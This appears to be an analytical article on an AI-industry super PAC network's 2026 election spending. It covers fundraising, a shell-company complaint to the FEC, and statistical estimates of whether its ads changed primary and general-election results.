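The network may have counted money that donors had promised but not yet paid, like the "commitments" in its launch announcement. Andreessen Horowitz paid another $25 million in February. Adding that to the January figure gives about $74.6 million, which fits the description "more than $70 million". Build American AI, whose donors are secret, may also have held some of the money.

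The three super PACs had raised a combined $75.8 million by early July 2026, according to Citation Needed, about $49 million less than the $125 million the network had supposedly raised by the end of 2025. The difference could be unpaid promises, donations to the nonprofit or money for state committees. Leading the Future seems to have attracted few new donations that spring. It had $51.1 million at the end of March, gave $20 million to its affiliates and finished June with $31.5 million, according to Axios.

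Some of the network's critics reached a similar total by counting the same money twice. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz, $50 million from their firm, $25 million from the Brockmans and $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity, which adds up to $125.1 million. But Leading the Future's first-quarter report describes the two men's latest donations as a "partnership attribution", meaning each partner's share of the firm's gift. Counting the firm's $50 million once reduces the total to $75.1 million.

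Guardrails Alliance appears to have made the same mistake. Its total of $125.5 million is $50 million higher than Leading the Future's receipts through March, including interest. The match with the Fox News figure seems to be a coincidence, because that figure was for 2025 alone, and counting the firm's gift twice in that year would have produced only about $75 million.

### The complaint about Summit Ridge

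The Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint on 5 May 2026, two weeks before Georgia's primary. It accused American Mission of using Summit Ridge, and Think Big of using Lantern Production Consultants LLC, as shell companies to conceal who was really receiving their money. The two super PACs had paid the companies more than $10.5 million in total.

The evidence is circumstantial but substantial. Summit Ridge and Lantern were both registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, and both use mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Neither has a website. Summit Ridge's only known clients are American Mission and American Mission Florida, and Lantern's only known client is Think Big. The super PACs reported paying the two companies for an unusually wide range of work. In Think Big's case, this included polling, research, direct mail and television advertising, which separate specialist firms usually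 do.

The complaint relies on 52 U.S.C. § 30104(b)(5)(A), which requires a political committee to identify everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. The law is less clear about subcontractors. In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to list the firms its media consultant hired. The FEC gave several reasons:

- The consultant was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it.
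- The two sides had negotiated their contract at arm's length, as independent businesses.
- The consultant did not have to work full-time for the campaign and expected to have other clients.

The Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern do not meet these conditions, so the super PACs must name the firms that did the work. It cites several cases in which the FEC acted against campaigns. In one, the 1996 Senate campaign of Louis "Woody" Jenkins paid for automated phone calls through its media consultant to hide its use of a phone company linked to the white supremacist David Duke. In another, Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a consultant to hide payments to Kent Sorenson, an Iowa state senator who supported her.

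Those cases were easier to prove because the FEC knew whom Jenkins and Bachmann had secretly paid and could show that the consultants had only passed on the money. The Campaign Legal Center cannot name any firm that Summit Ridge hired, and it acknowledges that public records do not show whether the company has officers or employees of its own. An investigation could answer both questions, but the FEC must find "reason to believe" that a violation occurred before it can open one.

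That step requires the votes of at least four commissioners, and a more recent case suggests they could be hard to get. In 2022, three commissioners explained their votes to dismiss a similar complaint against a committee called MAGA PAC. They said a committee has to name a subcontractor only if the company it paid was merely a conduit for money meant for someone else. American Mission could avoid that requirement by showing that Summit Ridge planned the advertising or chose where to place it. The Campaign Legal Center considers this reading of the law mistaken and has challenged the dismissal in court.

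The missing names also make it hard for outsiders to check whether a super PAC has followed the rule on shared contractors. In Kingston's race, the public can see how much Summit Ridge received but not which firms bought or produced the ads. Nor can it see whether any of those firms also worked for Kingston, though there is no evidence that any did.

The network does not seem to have answered the complaint publicly, and Leading the Future did not respond when The Intercept, which published Sledge's analysis, asked for comment in October. On 26 July, nearly three months after the complaint, American Mission again named only Summit Ridge as the recipient of its money. According to Bot Mutiny, the network had put more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies by late October, about three times the amount in the complaint. The FEC keeps pending complaints confidential, and no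 decision on this one appears to be public.

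## Whether the money changed the results

When the network announced the April pledge, Zac Moffatt said its success in earlier primaries had allowed it to expand. Fox News credited the money more directly, reporting that a six-figure ad buy "put" Laurie Buckhout over a crowded Republican field in North Carolina and that more than $1 million helped Melissa Bean defeat several opponents in a Democratic primary in Illinois. In Texas, the network spent $1.4 million on four Republicans, Jace Yarbrough, Jessica Steinmann, Chris Gober and Tom Sell, who all won or reached a runoff.

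### The earlier primaries

The six results Fox News reported were accurate, but it left out a loss. Jesse Jackson Jr. lost in Illinois's 2nd District on the same day Bean ran in the 8th. He had $1.43 million in support from the network, according to Guardrails Alliance. No other House candidate received as much from it in 2026.

| Candidate | Network's support | Result | Standing before the ads |
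|---|---|---|---|
| Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina | Six figures | Won | Crowded field, but she was the party's nominee in 2024 |
| Melissa Bean (D), Illinois | $1.14 million | Won | Competitive open seat, which she had held from 2005 to 2011 |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D), Illinois | $1.43 million | Lost | Competitive open seat, which he had held from 1995 to 2012 |
| Chris Gober (R), Texas | $748,000 | Won | Unclear |
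| Jace Yarbrough, Jessica Steinmann and Tom Sell (R), Texas | About $650,000 in total | Won or reached a runoff | Unclear |

Illinois offers the best comparison. Fortune (2026) reported that an unusual number of open seats had led to competitive races there. The network backed two former members of Congress seeking their old seats, and the one who received less money won. The other, Jackson, had gone to prison for misusing campaign funds. The $1.4 million spent to support him was not enough to overcome his disadvantages, but his defeat does not prove that the ads had no effect.

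The Texas results are weaker evidence than they first appear. Texas, like Georgia, requires a majority to win a primary, so a candidate who reaches a runoff has not yet won the nomination. Gober alone accounted for more than half of the $1.4 million. It is also unclear whether any of the four candidates was ahead before the ads began, so nobody can tell how much the money helped.

### Why groups that back favourites usually win

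A high success rate can come from choosing likely winners. Suppose a super PAC supports ten candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning without its help. It can expect nine or ten wins even if its ads change no votes. Statisticians call this selection bias. The group did not choose its races at random, so its record reflects both the effect of its money and its skill at picking candidates.

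Fairshake, the crypto super PAC on which the network modeled itself, shows how large the bias can be. After the November election, its spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how competitive they were:

| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Wins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
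| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |

If Fairshake had picked sides at random in the competitive races, it would have won half of them on average, and its overall win rate would still have been 90 percent. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side, because it put its largest sums into difficult races.

The bias can also hide a real effect, because a group that mostly helps underdogs may have a poor record even if its ads win many votes. Fairshake's 10 wins in 18 competitive races would be more impressive if most of those candidates had started behind than if they had started slightly ahead.

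The three nominations are weak evidence that the money changed the results, because all three candidates were already in strong positions in April. Jim Kingston was the presumed front-runner in Georgia, Aaron Flint had the support of nearly every leading Republican in Montana, and Chris McGowan was unopposed in Iowa. If, for illustration, Kingston had an 85 percent chance of being nominated without the network's help and Flint had a 90 percent chance, the chance that all three would win without it was about 77 percent.

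### The three races without the money

A better test is to divide the network's spending in each race by the number of votes the ads would have needed to win to change the result. This break-even price is the most the network could have paid per vote, on average, and still changed the result, so a higher price makes an effect more plausible.

| Change in the primary result | Votes that had to switch | Network's spending | Break-even price per vote |
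|---|---|---|---|
| Kingston has to face a runoff | 1,679 | $960,428 | $572 |
| Kingston finishes behind Pat Farrell | 12,417 | $960,428 | $77 |
| Flint finishes behind Christi Jacobsen | 11,147 | $590,428 | $53 |
| McGowan loses the nomination | No opponent | $34,665 | None |

**Georgia.** Kingston avoided a runoff by 1,679 votes, about one in 22 of his total. If supporters had stayed home instead of switching to another candidate, 3,358 of them would have had to do so to force a runoff, because each missing vote also lowers the number needed for a majority. The break-even price would then be $286.

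American Mission provided roughly a third of the money promoting Kingston, assuming his campaign spent the $1.86 million it had raised by 29 April. If every dollar had the same effect, all the advertising together would have had to add about 7 percentage points to his vote share for American Mission's spending to account for his 2.4-point margin above 50%. An effect that large is possible for a first-time candidate, but the last ads a voter sees usually matter less than the first, and many voters already knew the Kingston name.

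A runoff would probably not have cost Kingston the nomination. Even with 1,679 fewer votes, he would have led Farrell by more than 21,000, and Farrell would have needed nearly all the other candidates' supporters or a sharp change in turnout to win. At most, the money plausibly spared Kingston four more weeks of campaigning. A runoff might also have left him weaker in November, when he won by 7,655 votes, but his Democratic opponent, Amanda Hollowell, had to win a runoff too.

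**Montana.** Sources disagree on how much was spent on Flint, and this must be resolved before the spending can be compared with his lead. Stan gives $590,428, while the filings log on the website *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* gives $877,000 for the primary alone. The two sums cannot be for separate elections, because their total would make Flint the network's third-largest target of the year. He is not among the eight largest listed by Citation Needed, the last of whom received $985,500.

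The lower figure is probably his total for the year. It also fits the log's earlier entries, which totaled $555,000 by 18 May, if American Mission then paid for one more round of mailers at about $36,000. The network therefore probably spent about $1.59 million on the three primaries, 6 percent more than it pledged, rather than $1.87 million.

Flint led Jacobsen by 22,293 votes in the Montana Secretary of State's count, so 11,147 of his voters, more than a quarter, would have had to switch to Jacobsen to change the result. For American Mission's spending to have decided the race, it would have had to win those votes for $53 each, less than a tenth of the break-even price for avoiding a runoff in Georgia. The log's higher spending figure raises the price to $79, which is still low. Flint also had Trump's endorsement and more campaign money than Jacobsen, so he would almost certainly have won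 without the network.

The general election was much closer. Flint lost to Sam Forstag by 10,278 votes, so 5,140 people switching sides would have elected him. The network had helped Flint when he was well ahead, but it appears to have spent little or nothing on him that autumn. Forecasters rated Montana's 1st a toss-up, yet *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) described South Carolina's Senate race as the only competitive general election race the network entered.

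**Iowa.** McGowan was unopposed, so there was no primary result for the money to change.

### What research on campaign spending suggests

Political scientists have tried several ways to separate the effect of money from the strength of the candidates who attract it. Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, compared repeat House contests between the same two candidates. Because their personal strengths stayed roughly constant, changes in spending could help explain changes in the vote. He found that an extra $100,000, worth about $250,000 today, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

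At that rate, American Mission's $960,428 would have added at most 1.3 points to Kingston's share, about half of what separated him from a runoff. The spending on Flint would have added at most 0.8 points, and Jacobsen needed to take nearly 14 points from him to win. By the same estimate, Flint would have needed at least $1.5 million in extra spending to beat Forstag in the general election, assuming Forstag's supporters did not spend more in response.

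But Levitt studied general elections, and advertising may work better in primaries. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments, most of which tested direct contact such as mail, phone calls and visits. It found an average effect of zero on whom people voted for in general elections, but some persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party. The effect on Kingston's vote would have to be only about twice Levitt's upper estimate for the money to have prevented a runoff, which is quite possible in a primary. For Flint it would have to be about 17 times as large.

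Television ads also appear to matter more in less prominent races. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, which saw different numbers of ads. They found much larger effects in elections for lower offices than for president, likely because people know less about the candidates. Their study covered general elections too, but that reason applies even more strongly to a House primary with six names on the ballot.

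American Mission made its main payment for Kingston on 17 April, more than a month before the 19 May primary. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw, 2011) describes an experiment that randomly varied when and how heavily a Texas governor's campaign advertised in different markets. The ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect faded quickly. If most of the Kingston ads ran in April, they may have reached early voters but had little effect on people who voted on primary day.

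Trump's endorsements are even harder to separate from the money. He endorsed Kingston three days before American Mission paid for its ads, so any rise in Kingston's support could have come from either. Trump also often endorses front-runners, so their wins don't show how much his endorsement helped. His endorsement does not guarantee a win, since Randy Feenstra had it and lost the primary for governor of Iowa.

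Trump's support may hurt candidates in general elections. *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Ballard, Hassell and Heseltine, 2021) concluded that his endorsements in the 2018 midterms brought candidates money but helped their opponents more. This may be relevant to Flint, since 2026 was also a midterm with Trump in office. It has little bearing on Republican primaries, where Democrats who dislike Trump are not the main audience.

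### The race against Alex Bores

The network's largest effort was its campaign against Alex Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District on 23 June. Bores lost, so the campaign was a success by a simple count of wins and losses. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same AI safety law and supported a moratorium on new data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

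Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported that Lasher was expected to win and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. He has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network intervened and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat. But Calvin opposes the network, and groups favouring stricter AI rules also spent $19 million supporting Bores, by Rogelberg's count, more than twice what the network spent against him. That money could explain much of his rise, and the network's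 ads could still have cost him votes.

The margin was so small that the ads may have kept Bores out of Congress, but the network gained little in policy because the winner also supported the law. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto did not celebrate the result. He told Axios that the network would continue to support candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant to warn other politicians that they can expect to become targets if they lead a push for AI rules without the industry's input. The magazine The Argument wrote that Fairshake's victories in 2024 probably made many other candidates hesitant to propose rules on crypto.

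If the network's aim was deterrence, the early evidence is discouraging. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won a state senate contest after openly criticizing AI super PACs. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios concluded that challenging the industry was not proving politically toxic. The money could still deter some politicians from proposing bills, but election results would not show that.

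### The network's full record

By Citation Needed's count, the network spent $37.6 million across 50 races in 2026:

| Type of spending | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | 50% |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | 28% |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | 22% |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | 0% |

Essentially all of the network's spending against Democrats targeted Bores, so it ran only one substantial negative campaign all year. Another $5.2 million went to Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. The other 48 races received an average of about $500,000. Kingston got nearly twice that amount, Flint got slightly more than the average, and McGowan got far less.

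No complete tally of the network's wins and losses is available, but White's *Election results* tracks primaries for AI and crypto super PACs together. The super PACs achieved their goal in 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent. Only 72 percent of their primary money was on the winning side, because they tended to spend more on the races they lost. Crypto groups spent much more than AI groups, so these figures are only a rough guide to the network's results.

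The network did worse in the general election. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", as Stan reported. The network spent roughly $10 million on the general election, nearly half of it on that race, and most of the other candidates it helped were in safe seats. AI and crypto groups together were on the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races to be called, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. That count mostly reflects crypto spending, including $64 million in a failed attempt to stop Sherrod Brown's return to the Senate from Ohio.

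The Democratic wave explains many of these defeats. Half of the network's money supported Republicans, and Stan, citing a Fortune tally of the closest races, reported that most Republicans backed by either side of the AI dispute lost. Because candidates backed by the regulation side also lost, it is hard to read the results as a verdict on the network's policies.

Voters' priorities suggest the same conclusion. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5 percent of respondents named AI or data centers as the issue that mattered most to their vote. Another survey, of more than 6,000 people, ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues. Stan reported that data centers lost in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, but voters can reject an industry in a referendum without that issue deciding a House race.

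Hashim reached a similar conclusion the day after the election. He wrote that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's super PACs had done poorly while those favouring safety rules "won big". He expected members of Congress to fear the industry's money less and thought a strong AI law had become much more likely.

Praise for the safety groups warrants the same caution as the network's April claims. Those groups also chose their candidates, many of whom benefited from the same Democratic wave. According to Hashim and colleagues, industry groups complained before the election that their opponents were preparing to take credit for wins they had not caused. The complaint is reasonable, but it applies equally to Moffatt's explanation for the April pledge.

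Hashim's argument about fear does not depend on what caused the results, since a well-publicized loss damages a group's reputation even if the loss had other causes. White likewise wrote that the crypto industry's leverage comes largely from lawmakers' fear of its dominance.

The network's spokesperson described to Axios a "deep bench" of allies, which is a broader aim than winning particular races. Given that aim, small sums for safe candidates make sense even if they change no results, provided the winners later vote as the network hopes. But the network has not always chosen candidates who clearly share its views. Hashim and Irwin (2026) pointed out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

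Some of the network's backers had lost confidence before November. A spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted donating, and Greg Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI staff objected. Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

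The network still had just over $20 million after the election. In October, Hashim and Irwin predicted that it would make no big moves before the vote, but it then spent heavily in South Carolina. They also expected it to regroup for 2028 with a more partisan plan, which would mean giving up the bipartisan approach it had copied from Fairshake.
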